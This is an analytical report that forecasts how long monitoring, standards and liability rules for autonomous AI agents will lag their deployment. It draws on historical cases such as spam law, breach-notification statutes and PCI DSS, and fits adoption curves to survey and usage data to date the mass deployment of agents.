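# Forecasting how far oversight of autonomous AI agents will trail their deployment

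## Defining the lag between deployment and oversight

Oversight lag is the time between the mass deployment of a technology and effective oversight of it. AI agents are in that period now, because companies are using them while the tools for monitoring them, the specifications for checking them and the rules on liability for their mistakes are still being developed. Forecasts of how long the lag will last rely mainly on how long it lasted for earlier technologies. Much of the difficulty lies in the definitions, because two careful people using different ones can look at the same history and report a lag of three years or nearly thirty.

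### AI agents and the oversight of them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools that change things outside the conversation. A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent typically runs the same kind of language model in a loop. The model reads the goal and the current situation, then writes an instruction for a tool, such as a command to run or a payment to make. Ordinary software carries out the instruction and passes the result back to the model, which picks the next step. The loop continues until the model finishes or somebody stops it. For example, a chatbot asked about an overdue invoice will draft a reminder, while an agent can look up the customer, send the reminder and then change the account record.

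The line is blurry in places. A chatbot that searches the web before it answers is using a tool, but it falls outside the definition because it only reads. If it is also allowed to submit a form on one of those web pages, it meets the definition. The difference matters for oversight because the chatbot's output can then take effect without anyone having to read it first.

Monitoring is the ability of operators or outsiders to see what agents are doing, detect trouble and stop it. For the invoice agent, that might mean a log of every tool call, an alert if it emails hundreds of customers by mistake, and an off switch. A standard is an agreed technical specification that people can use to check a product or an organisation. It might require the agent to ask a person before making any payment above a set sum, and specify how to test whether it does. Liability is the set of rules that determine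 who must pay for harm. If the agent sends money to a forged account, the loss could fall on the firm that deployed it, the company that assembled the software or the developer of the model.

Any of these can exist without the others, so each gets its own lag. For example, a firm may monitor its agents closely even when no agreed specification exists, and a court may award damages for a failure that no log captured. Oversight counts as effective when it is in force, covers most deployments and leads somebody to act, so an announcement or a voluntary pledge does not qualify.

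### Why rules come after the technology

Writers on technology policy use the term "pacing problem" for the general pattern of innovation outpacing laws and regulations. Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, an article for the American Academy of Actuaries, reserves the term for an inordinate gap, because some gap is normal and part of it is deliberate. Regulators wait to see whether a product will survive, and they want evidence from real use before they write rules that they hope never to rewrite. Procedure adds further delay, since a US agency usually spends months or years drafting a rule, then publishes the draft, collects comments and makes changes before issuing the final version.

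Oversight may also lag because several agencies each have a partial claim to the same product and lose time working out which is responsible. Some companies deliberately enter a business of doubtful legality and grow fast enough that a ban becomes politically awkward. Margan's example is Uber under its former chief executive Travis Kalanick. Margan also separates hard law, which a government can enforce, from soft law, which works through reputation and moral pressure. Anyone dating a lag has to distinguish the two, because a voluntary code can seem to end the lag even though no one is legally required to follow it.

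David Collingridge's 1980 book, *The Social Control of Technology*, describes the underlying dilemma. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, businesses and habits have formed around the technology and changing it has become expensive. Collingridge's dilemma is a reason to expect lags even from competent regulators, but it doesn't indicate how long the lags will be.

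*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, argues that law should not chase technology at all. According to the article, technological forecasts are unreliable, and early legislation has hidden harms, such as biased enforcement and regulators who come to serve the industry they regulate. It argues that courts do better by extending old, general rules one case at a time. If that is right, a long wait for a statute is not a failure, and the date to record is that of the first court decision. The history of junk email gives this view some support but also raises serious problems for it.

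Regulatory lag means that use comes first and rules follow, whereas regulatory delay means that a product exists but nobody may use it until an authority approves it. New medicines face delay, while most software and most agents face lag because a developer can usually release them without asking anybody. A technology that waits for approval has an oversight lag of zero or less, so a set of past cases drawn only from products released without prior approval will never include one. Base rates from such a set apply only to technologies that ship without permission, and can't be used to estimate how often governments make a technology wait.

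*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) divides the delay more finely. The paper is about robots and their effect on work, but part of its scheme also applies to software agents. Observational lag is the time until deployment and its effects become reliably visible. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response by the responsible institutions. Distributive lag is the time until help reaches the workers or regions that deployment harms. The lags often occur in that order, but not always, since institutions can stay badly matched to a problem even when they have plenty of data on it.

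Liu's test of a substantive response is the most useful piece for dating when oversight responds. A response counts if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded adjustment scheme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. Liu also wants coverage reported alongside the time intervals, because a sector can react quickly to known deployments and still have a large lag if only a small share of deployments is reported.

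For agents, monitoring bears on the observational lag, while standards and liability belong to the institutional lag. The forecast leaves out distributive lag, which concerns wages and retraining. Opening a formal review would end the institutional lag as Liu defines it, but effective oversight requires a rule that has taken effect, covers most deployments and is enforced.

### The record sheet

Each historical case goes onto the same sheet, which has room for seven dates:

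1. Product launch: the first release to users outside the organisation that built it.
2. Mass deployment: the date at which use passes a stated share of a stated population, such as 10% of firms. Adoption surveys supply this one.
3. First major incident: the first widely reported breach, accident or loss that the technology caused or made possible.
4. First voluntary guidance: the first code or scheme that carries no penalty.
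5. First binding rule: the first law or regulation written for the technology, dated from the day it takes force and not from the vote.
6. First enforcement: the first suit, order or penalty under such a rule.
7. Wide coverage: the date from which enforced requirements reach most deployments.

Oversight becomes effective once the last three events have all happened. If any of them has not happened yet, the entry stays blank and the case is censored, meaning that it gives only a minimum for the lag.

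The sheet gives two measures of lag. The lag from mass deployment is the date of effective oversight minus the date of mass deployment. The lag from the first major incident is the date of effective oversight minus the date of that incident. The two can differ widely. Suppose a technology reaches a tenth of firms in 2000, causes its first major incident in 2009 and comes under effective oversight in 2011. The lag from deployment is eleven years and the lag from the incident is two. The deployment lag measures how long people used the technology without effective oversight, and the incident lag measures how quickly institutions acted once they had a reason to. The incident lag is less reliable, because "widely reported" depends on what newspapers chose to cover, and some technologies cause harm without any single newsworthy event.

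### Junk email and the choice of end date

The measured lag for unsolicited commercial email, or spam, depends heavily on the end date. The Internet Society's *The History of Spam* (2014) traces the first case to 1978, when users of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, received an advertisement for a presentation by the Digital Equipment Corporation. Spam stayed rare for years. The first major incident came in April 1994, when two lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their services for the US green-card lottery on more than 5,500 boards of the discussion network Usenet, by the count in *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet*, published in Issues in Science and Technology.

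The first mass mailings need a separate date because Usenet was not email. *Spam King* (Garfinkel, 1996) profiles Jeff Slaton, a former seller of Yellow Pages advertisements who began bulk advertising in July 1995 and charged clients $425 a time. Slaton first posted to Usenet, but by October the messages were also going directly to individual mailboxes, and he boasted of reaching six to eight million people. July 1995 is therefore accurate to within a few months. It marks the start of a trade rather than the 10% threshold that a full record sheet would require, but it is adequate for an illustration. Garfinkel's *The King of Spam* reported that year that federal law banned unsolicited faxes but had no equivalent ban for email.

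Courts acted first. In November 1996 Judge Weiner held that a bulk mailer, Cyber Promotions, had no free-speech right to send America Online subscribers unsolicited advertisements. On 3 February 1997, in *CompuServe Incorporated vs. Cyber Promotions, Inc*, Judge Graham (1997) granted CompuServe, another online service, an injunction against the same firm. The legal ground was trespass, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court finds ‘junk’ e-mail is trespass against CompuServe* (1997). This required no new law, as *Law Proofing the Future* would recommend.

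The first state spam law, the Nevada Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 13* (1997), can be dated either to its approval on 8 July 1997 or to 1 July 1998, when it took effect. It let recipients claim at least $10 for each offending message, but exempted advertisers who identified the message as an advertisement, gave a name and address, and explained how to decline further mail. Sorkin, in *Spam Legislation in the United States*, confirms that only one state legislated in 1997. Washington followed with *Washington House Bill 2752* (1998), and by 2003, 36 states had such laws.

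President George W. Bush signed the federal law, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, on 16 December 2003 (White House, 2003; Smith, 2004), and it took effect on 1 January 2004. The Act allowed marketers to email anyone if they identified themselves truthfully and offered a way to opt out. It also overrode most state spam laws, including two that had required consent in advance. When it took effect, coverage widened but the obligation on senders in those two states weakened, which a single entry for "first binding rule" does not show.

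Enforcement of CAN-SPAM came quickly. An internet provider filed the first private suit on 27 February 2004, according to Holland & Knight's *New Federal Anti-Spam Law Update* (2004). The Department of Justice (2004) announced the first arrests on 29 April, together with civil actions by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. But some enforcement against spammers predated the law. The FTC counted 62 actions against fraudulent operations that relied on spam, and had brought most of them under its general powers before CAN-SPAM existed.

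None of this reduced the volume of junk mail much. The trespass rulings applied old law quickly and stopped the defendants they named. But years later, and well into the wave of state laws, spam was still rising, from 8% of all email in January 2001 to 56% in November 2003, according to figures Smith cites from the filtering company Brightmail. The new federal statute covered the whole country, but nearly all spammers ignored it at first. *Issues in Science and Technology* cites a count by the security company MX Logic in which 97% of spam in 2004 broke the new rules.

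Sender authentication is a technical standard that eventually reached most email senders. The protocol that carries email lets a sender write any return address. With sender authentication, the owner of a domain publishes records that let a receiving server check whether a message really comes from that domain. The owner can also add an instruction to quarantine or reject messages that fail the check. The Computer History Museum's *Email Bibliographic Timeline* (2022) dates the first attempt at this to June 2004. Sender authentication was optional for senders for most of the next two decades.

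Then the large mail providers made authentication compulsory. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) announced on 3 October 2023 that anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses would have to authenticate them by February 2024. Yahoo's requirement took effect that same month, according to DigiCert's *New policies aim to reduce the amount of unwanted messages*. Microsoft applied a similar rule to Outlook.com from 5 May 2025. Again, the official date slightly overstates the rule's effect. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* describes gradual enforcement, with rejections increasing only from November 2025, and the requirement protects personal Gmail accounts but not business ones.

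| End date | When | Years from first mass mailings (July 1995) | Years from first major incident (April 1994) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction under trespass law | February 1997 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Nevada's law in force | July 1998 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| CAN-SPAM in force | January 2004 | 8.5 | 9.7 |
| First federal enforcement of CAN-SPAM | April 2004 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| Gmail and Yahoo require authentication | February 2024 | 28.6 | 29.8 |
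| Gmail steps up rejections | November 2025 | 30.3 | 31.6 |

For email, at least, the choice of start date isn't worth arguing over. Measuring from the first incident instead of the first mass mailings changes every estimate of the lag by a little over a year, while switching the end date changes it by almost three decades.

The seven dates also do not follow the order of the sheet. The incident came before the mass mailings. The voluntary scheme that Smith describes, an opt-out list from the Direct Marketing Association, opened in January 2000, a year and a half after Nevada's law took effect. A forecaster who waited for voluntary guidance as a sign of coming law would have missed that law. The association conceded in October 2002 that the list was not enough.

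The right row depends on the kind of oversight. For liability, the wide-coverage entry should probably stay blank because, although CAN-SPAM was in force and had its first cases within four months, 97% of its targets break it, so it does not cover most of them in any useful sense. For the standard, February 2024 is the earliest defensible date and November 2025 the cautious one. Private companies wrote that requirement, not a legislature, but it still counts because a sender who ignores it loses access to the recipient. Even so, Kaspersky (2026) classed 44.99% of global email traffic in 2025 as spam. Authentication cannot fix that alone, since it only establishes who sent a message.

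Nearly twenty of the standard's twenty-nine years came after the first attempt at authentication. Most of the wait seems to have been for somebody with enough leverage to make the standard compulsory, since compliance seems to have been fast once it was required. A 2017 directive ordered US federal agencies to adopt DMARC, which specifies what a receiving server should do with a message that fails authentication. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that adoption rose from about 14% to over 91% within eighteen months. Federal agencies are a small group that takes orders, so other senders might have moved more slowly.

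## Dating mass deployment with adoption curves

For junk email, the choice of start date changed the thirty-year lag by little more than a year. But coding agents became common products only in 2025, so a one-year mistake in their start date could be bigger than the whole lag so far. A workable threshold for mass deployment of agents is 10% adoption, and usable data exist for firms and software projects.

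Nobody has counted agent use in either population month by month, so the date of the 10% crossing has to be estimated from an adoption curve, a plot of the share of a population using a technology over time. These curves are usually S-shaped, because use grows slowly while few people know about the technology, then quickly, then slowly again once most people who want it have it.

### The logistic curve and the Bass model

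The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic:

A(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

A(t) is the share using the technology at time t, and K is the ceiling, the share that will ever use it. The midpoint t0 is the date when use reaches half of K, and r is the growth rate per year. Going from 10% to 90% of K takes ln(81)/r years, or about 4.39/r, which is almost nine years when r is 0.5.

The formula rearranges to ln(A/(K − A)) = r(t − t0), which is a straight line in t. Given an assumed value for K, two survey results are enough to calculate r and t0.

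The ceiling, K, is the hard parameter to choose. While A is small compared with K, the curve is almost exactly exponential: A(t) ≈ K·exp(−r·t0)·exp(r·t). Early data can therefore determine r and the product K·exp(−r·t0), but not K and the midpoint t0 separately. Doubling K and moving t0 later by ln(2)/r years (1.4 years if r is 0.5) hardly changes the early part of the curve. The data can distinguish the two curves only when growth visibly slows, and by then much of the spread is over.

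The marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed a related model in 1969 that separates two reasons for adopting:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the fraction of eventual users who have already adopted, so the share of the whole population that has adopted is K times F. The parameter p is the rate at which people adopt independently of others, perhaps because of an advertisement. The parameter q measures imitation, which grows stronger as more people adopt. If p is zero, the model becomes a logistic curve with r equal to q. If p is large, there is no slow start. The Bass model also requires a value for K, which early data do not provide.

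Imitation seems to matter for agents. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, tracked Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, after the company made a coding agent widely available to them. An engineer's odds of trying it were 216% higher when more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same second-level manager already used it than when none did. The comparison controls for week and division, but teams doing similar work may find the tool useful at the same time without imitating each other. Engineers who had used an older AI assistant most were more likely to try the agent but less likely to keep using it. A curve that counts everyone who has ever tried an agent will therefore run above one that counts only current users.

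### How fast earlier technologies spread

For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) surveyed more than 10,000 working-age Americans in August and November 2024. They modelled their questions on those the US government had asked about computers since 1984, so their results can be compared unusually cleanly with adoption of the personal computer (PC). In their draft, 39.6% of respondents used generative AI two years after the launch of ChatGPT. The published version revises that to 45%. According to a St. Louis Fed post (2024) with the same title, the internet took five years to reach about 40% and the PC took twelve.

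Generative AI's lead over the PC came mostly from use outside work. In the draft, 27% of workers used generative AI for their jobs after two years, against 25% for the PC after three. Outside work, the figures were 34% for generative AI and 5% for the PC. Bick and colleagues think cost is a likely reason, since PCs were expensive and many AI products are free.

These comparisons depend on which launch year is used. The paper dates the PC's launch to 1981, when the IBM PC came out, but three popular home computers had been on sale since 1977, and counting from then would make PC adoption look slower. The researchers chose their launch dates partly by asking ChatGPT. Dating from 10% adoption instead avoids having to choose a launch year.

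The growth rates below come from logistic curves with a ceiling of 100%, each drawn through two points for one technology. The second point for generative AI comes from *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025), which reported that 54.6% of adults under 65 used it, ten percentage points more than a year earlier.

| Technology (US) | Earlier point | Later point | r per year | Years from 10% to 90% |
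|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 20% in year 3 | 70% in year 22 | 0.12 | 37 |
| Internet | 20% in year 2 | 60% in year 7 | 0.36 | 12 |
| Generative AI | 45% in year 2 | 55% in year 3 | 0.40 | 11 |

On this measure, generative AI is now spreading only slightly faster than the internet did. Its lead comes from the first two years. Extended backwards, its logistic curve passes 10% use in late 2019, three years before ChatGPT existed, so the logistic is plainly the wrong shape for the early period. A Bass curve with a large p describes that period better, because millions of people tried a free website without waiting for others to adopt it first. A forecaster who had fitted a logistic to the first two years would have expected much faster growth in the third than occurred.

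A technology's arrival and its intensity of use are also separate. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, fitted diffusion curves for 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. They let each country's curve shift sideways to reflect how late the technology arrived, and up or down to reflect how intensively people used it. On average, a technology reached a country 42 years after its invention. (They call this delay the adoption lag, which is unrelated to oversight.) Over time, the gap in arrival between rich and poor countries narrowed, while the gap in intensity widened. Comin (2016) notes that mobile phones and the internet reached both groups within a very few years.

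The horizontal shift corresponds roughly to t0, and the vertical shift to K. If the history of whole countries is indicative, a technology that arrives early and everywhere may still reach very different ceilings in different places. Agents arrive almost everywhere at once because a vendor can sell them over the internet, so their arrival date is a poor guide to how many firms will come to depend on them.

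### Firms that use any AI

No official survey counts the US firms that use agents, but the Census Bureau counts those that use AI of any kind. Every two weeks it sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses, out of a sample of 1.2 million. Any firm that uses agents uses AI, so this count is an upper limit on the number that use agents. The limit isn't quite strict, because some employees evidently use AI at firms that don't count themselves as users. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, while 23% had workers who used it for their tasks.

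The 18% gives the curve its first point. The second comes from *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper by Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. According to TechInformed, it puts the share at just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026. With a ceiling of 100%, the arithmetic is short:

- ln(0.18/0.82) = −1.52 in mid-December 2025
- ln(0.21/0.79) = −1.32 in mid-May 2026
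- r = 0.19 / (5/12 of a year) ≈ 0.46 per year
- time from December 2025 to the midpoint = 1.52/0.46 ≈ 3.3 years

Half of US firms would then be using AI by about April 2029, and adoption would take nine and a half years to rise from 10% to 90% of firms.

That date is sensitive to small changes in the data. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied, reproduces the Census results survey by survey, and the seven surveys that ended in the second quarter average 20.4%, not 21%. Using 20.4% in the same calculation lowers r to 0.37 and moves the midpoint by nine months, to January 2030.

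A longer stretch of data helps. The same series rises from 17.3% in the survey that ended on 16 November 2025 to 24.6% in the one that ended on 4 October 2026. A curve through those two points has an r of 0.50 and reaches half of firms in December 2028. A least-squares fit to all 24 surveys in between gives practically the same r and a date in early 2029. But all of these assume that every firm will eventually use AI. With lower ceilings, curves through exactly the same end points look like this:

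| Assumed ceiling K | r per year | Midpoint of the curve | 10% of firms | Share at the start of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | December 2028 | August 2024 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.69 | October 2026 | October 2024 | 41% |
| 30% | 1.37 | August 2025 | February 2025 | 30% |

In late April 2026, halfway between the end points, the three curves lie between 20.7% and 21.4%. The surveys nearest that date found 19.8% and 19.5%. The curve with the 30% ceiling misses by the most, so that ceiling is probably too low. But the survey result fell by 1.4 points between two successive surveys that winter, and the other two curves are only 0.2 points apart, so we cannot use the series to choose between the curves.

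Executives' expectations suggest that AI adoption will level off below 100% of firms. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms were already using AI. In a later survey of this kind, summarised in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026), a net 4% of firms expected to start using it within three years. Together the figures suggest that adoption in that group of firms will level off in the low seventies. However, firms have a record of accurate forecasts only over short periods. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that their six-month predictions came within two percentage points on average, and that adoption was at first slower than they expected and then,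 for a while, faster.

The dates in the table's 10% column vary much less than those in the other columns. Changing the ceiling from 100% to 30% moves the date when adoption reaches 10% of firms by six months, but it moves the date for half of firms from 2028 to never. A low threshold is more practical because adoption reaches it close to the existing data, and the unknown ceiling barely affects the date.

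Changes in a survey's wording can move the date of mass deployment by about a year. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". The think tank EIG reports that use on that wording rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. The new question covered any business function, and the next result was 17.3%. A 10% threshold therefore dates mass deployment of AI to September 2025 on the strict measure and to about a year earlier on the broad one. Figures in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), also support the earlier date. The old measure grew by 3.9 points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, so it stood near 5.7% in September 2024. If the new wording had raised that figure in the same proportion as from 10% to 17.3%, the result would have been almost exactly 10%.

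The question changed again on 19 October 2026, when, following an executive order, its wording began to refer to "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The two results published since then, 24.2% and 25.0%, suggest that businesses understood the new term.

Measured adoption depends as much on the population surveyed as on the wording of the question. In three surveys from late 2025 that Allen compares, about 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at a firm that used AI in some form. These figures can all be right, because about 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employ over half of the workforce. Adoption rates are higher in surveys of executives largely because those surveys give more weight to big employers.

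The curve for large firms is also faster. Willison charts AI use at firms with 250 or more employees rising from around 30% in early 2026 to about 41% in October. With a ceiling of 100%, that implies an r of roughly 0.7 and a midpoint in spring 2027, more than a year and a half before the midpoint for all firms. Smaller firms slow average adoption. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones.

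### Measures of agent use

Data on agents come mostly from vendors and from traces the software leaves behind. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed usage of Codex, an agent for coding and office work that OpenAI first released in April 2025. Its weekly users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. In the four weeks to mid-June, 17.3% of organisational users active on ChatGPT or Codex used Codex, compared with under 1% of individual users.

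Those percentages are shares of OpenAI's customers, not of firms or of the public. They also undercount agent use, because customers may use a rival's product and because ChatGPT can browse the web and run code. In one week in June, 21.9% of the model's turns in ChatGPT used an outside tool, compared with 60.3% in Codex. Codex's share of output is much larger than its share of users, because the few people who use it use it heavily. It produced 63.3% of the text that organisational users generated across the two products, and 16.5% for individuals.

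Fivefold growth in five months corresponds to an r of about 3.9, nearly eight times the Census rate. Suppose 3.6% of firms were using agents in June 2026 (17.3% of the 20.6% using any AI). Half of firms would then have agents by April 2027 at the Codex rate, or by early 2033 at the Census rate. The Codex rate is surely too high to last, because one product can grow by taking customers from others, and OpenAI launched desktop apps and opened Codex to free accounts during the same period. But the Census rate mostly describes older and simpler uses of AI, and agents have been spreading faster than those.

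In software development, the evidence is closer to a real population. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, for signs of coding agents. These signs included project instruction files, which some agents read, and co-author signatures, which many agents add to their changes. The researchers estimated that 22.2% of projects had used an agent by 21 February 2026, with a high estimate of 28.66%. Instruction and settings files alone turned up in 12.08%. The researchers saw rapid growth in adoption from March 2025.

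Counting traces can overstate current use, because a trace shows only that a project used an agent at some point. Undercounting is probably the larger error, since developers can switch the signatures off. Murphy-Hill and colleagues object that a "non-adopter" in data like these may be someone whose use is invisible. GitHub projects are also not firms, and many belong to hobbyists.

What agents can do has also changed. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools built for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it and tools that act, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools' share of use, measured by downloads, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Download data were available for only 42,498 of the tools, and nobody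 knows how often agents called the downloaded tools.

The rise from 27% to 65% is a change in the mix of tools, not in the share of any population, so it does not help to date the 10% crossing. It does affect what the crossing means, because the definition of an agent covers only tools that change something outside the conversation, and before 2025 most downloads were of tools that could not. Software development accounts for 90% of downloads, which is good reason to give it its own start date.

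### The start dates

In software development, mass deployment means that 10% of public GitHub projects have used a coding agent, and the best single estimate for when that happened is October 2025. A straight line from zero in March 2025 to 22.2% the following February crosses 10% in early August. A logistic curve from 1% in March to the same February figure crosses it in mid-November. The true date probably lies between the two, and the estimate is closer to the logistic date because technologies normally spread along an S-shaped curve. The range runs from July 2025, when a straight line to the high estimate crosses 10%, to February 2026, by which time the files alone put the share above 10%.

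The date when 10% of US employer businesses had at least one person using an agent for work is much less certain. August 2026 is the most defensible choice. The date can hardly be earlier than about September 2024, when the share of firms using any kind of AI reached 10%. Narrowing it further requires a guess at how many AI-using firms also use agents.

Suppose that AI-using firms resemble OpenAI's organisational customers, and that each person who uses AI at a firm has a 17.3% chance of using an agent. A firm with three such people then has a 43% chance (1 − 0.827³) of having at least one agent user. If AI-using firms typically have three such people, agents reach 10% of all firms when AI reaches 23% of them. The Census series passed 23% in the survey that ended on 23 August 2026.

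The number three is a judgement based on how small most US firms are. The estimate could be too high because colleagues copy each other, so agent users are concentrated in fewer firms than they would be if each person adopted independently, and because companies that pay for OpenAI's business plans are probably keener on AI than most. It could be too low because the 17.3% excludes all rival products and any growth since June.

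If there are five users per firm and organisational use grows at the same rate as Codex overall, agents reach 10% of firms in early May 2026. If there is only one user per firm, agents were at 3.6% of firms in June and would reach 10% in September 2026 at the Codex growth rate, or in August 2028 at the Census rate. The range for firms is therefore May 2026 to August 2028, with most of the probability in the first year.

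| Population | Threshold | Start date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public software projects on GitHub | 10% have used a coding agent | October 2025 | July 2025 to February 2026 |
| US employer businesses | 10% have someone using an agent for work | August 2026 | May 2026 to August 2028 |

As of December 2026, coding agents have been in mass deployment for about fourteen months. Agents in firms generally have been in mass deployment for about four months, though there is a real chance that they have not yet reached the threshold. A single Census question about agents would resolve most of this uncertainty, and its answer should replace the August estimate once available.

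## Collecting timelines from earlier computing platforms

Agents have been in mass deployment for at most fourteen months, which is too short a record to extrapolate from. Web commerce, cloud computing, connected devices and social media went through the same stage earlier, and their laws and standards have dates that anyone can check. None of the four has a complete record sheet, though, even now.

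### Web commerce

Web shops opened in the mid-1990s, and roughly a tenth of Americans had bought something from one by mid-1999. That date is an estimate, because the surveys start after the share had passed 10%. Pew Research Center found that 22% of adults had bought something online by June 2000. NTIA's *Online Activities*, a US Commerce Department survey, put shopping and banking together at 13.3% of people in August 2000, and shopping alone at 21.0% in September 2001. (The text describes these as shares of internet users, but they must be shares of the whole population, because the survey's breakdown by income shows 26% to 49% of users shopping.) A logistic curve through the two NTIA points crosses 10% in December 1999. Pew's higher figure implies an earlier date, so mid-1999 could be wrong by a year either way.

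This only works if the threshold for mass deployment is a share of people. Pew Research Center's *Online Shopping* reports that web shops took only 3.4% of US retail sales in the third quarter of 2007, so a threshold of 10% of sales would put the start of mass deployment later than that.

The first major incident came in January 2000. A hacker using the name Maxus stole about 300,000 card numbers from the online music shop CD Universe and demanded a ransom, which CBS News put at $300,000 and Krastev (2001) at more than $100,000. The company refused, and Maxus posted thousands of the numbers online. In March 2001, *Advisory 01-003* from NIPC, an FBI unit, described more than 40 victims in 20 states and over a million stolen card numbers. The thieves had used flaws in Windows NT for which Microsoft had been releasing free patches since 1998. They then contacted each company by fax, email or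 telephone to extort money, and no law required the company to tell its customers.

The card industry responded before any legislature did. In June 2001 Visa made a security programme compulsory for every business that held its card data. *Written Statement of Mark MacCarthy* (MacCarthy, 2003), submitted to the US Senate, lists the programme's twelve requirements, including a working firewall, current patches and encryption of data sent over public networks. The industry had a direct reason to act because Visa promised cardholders that they would not pay for fraudulent charges. *Prepared testimony of W. Joseph Majka* (Majka, 2009), given to Congress on Visa's behalf, states that card-issuing banks bore most of the loss.

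A break-in at a state data centre in April 2002 prompted California to pass the first law requiring breach notices. The centre held payroll records for 265,000 state employees. Skinner (2003) recounts the case in *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act*. The server sat outside the centre's firewall and lacked a patch that would have stopped the attack. Staff discovered the intrusion on 7 May, and the employees heard about it on 21 May. State Senator Steve Peace then rewrote an existing privacy bill to deal with such breaches. The bill history in Plural Policy's *SB 1386* shows that the Senate had passed the earlier version on 11 April, before staff discovered the breach. The governor signed the new version on 25 September, less than five months after the discovery. Starting with a bill that had already passed the Senate surely sped this up.

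The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) took effect on 1 July 2003. It required any business operating in California to tell residents if an unauthorised person had acquired their unencrypted data, meaning a name together with a Social Security number, a driver's licence number, or an account or card number with its access code. Customers harmed by a violation could sue. The law set no fixed deadline and did not require businesses to secure the data. It also let police delay a notice, even though in the payroll case investigators had told the data centre to keep quiet.

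Visa wanted a narrower duty to notify. MacCarthy argued that companies should send notices only when there is clear evidence of fraud, since closing accounts costs money and too many alerts make the real ones harder to spot. Skinner replied that cardholders are protected only if they catch false charges in time, and that they check their statements more carefully once they know of a theft. Skinner's argument seems stronger, because merchants rarely disclosed thefts voluntarily and victims of identity theft typically took fourteen months to discover it.

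Other states followed after February 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint revealed that it had sold personal records to criminals. ChoicePoint at first notified only Californians, because only California required it to, and residents of other states objected. By December 2006, 34 states had passed security laws for personal data, according to Stevens's *Data Security* (2007), which credits California's law with bringing most of the known breaches to light. Stevens's *Federal Information Security and Data Breach Notification Laws* (2008) counts 39 states in January 2008, and the Congressional Research Service's *Data Security Breach Notification Laws* gives a later total of 46. The last two states were Alabama, whose law took effect on 1 June 2018, and South Dakota, whose law took effect one month later (ZwillGen, *Data Security*).

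The wide-coverage entry could therefore be December 2006 or July 2018. December 2006 is better because the sheet records when requirements reached most deployments, and a national retailer that had to notify customers in 34 states had little to gain from not notifying those in the other 16. Congress repeatedly debated a federal law but never passed a general one, so Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) still compares 51 separate statutes. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, considers them effectively a nationwide rule with variations, and notes that they define personal information narrowly.

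Meanwhile, Visa and MasterCard had merged their security requirements into a single standard, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Visa's *Security Standards* dates this to 2004, and Seaman (2020) notes that many people date it to December of that year, though the controls have a longer history. The PCI Security Standards Council, which now maintains the standard, lists its first release as September 2006 in *Celebrating 20 Years*. But the council's founding announcement, *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006), introduced version 1.1, so there must have been an earlier version.

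The standard had little effect in its first years. Among the largest US merchants, 12% had validated their compliance in March 2006. *PCI Compliance Among Retailers Growing* (Schuman, 2008) puts the share at 36% that December and 65% in October 2007. It reached 77% by the end of 2007. Visa (2008) credited education, financial incentives and fines. It charged the fines to merchants' banks, at $25,000 a month for each large merchant that missed a deadline of 30 September 2007. The fines can't explain all of the rise, since compliance had tripled before Visa announced them. The retailer TJX also disclosed in January 2007 that thieves had taken at least 45.7 million card numbers, according to *Senate Report 110-70* (U.S. Senate), and this must have made other merchants take compliance more seriously. October 2007 is a reasonable date for effective oversight by a standard, because by then most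 large merchants complied and the banks of those that didn't faced fines.

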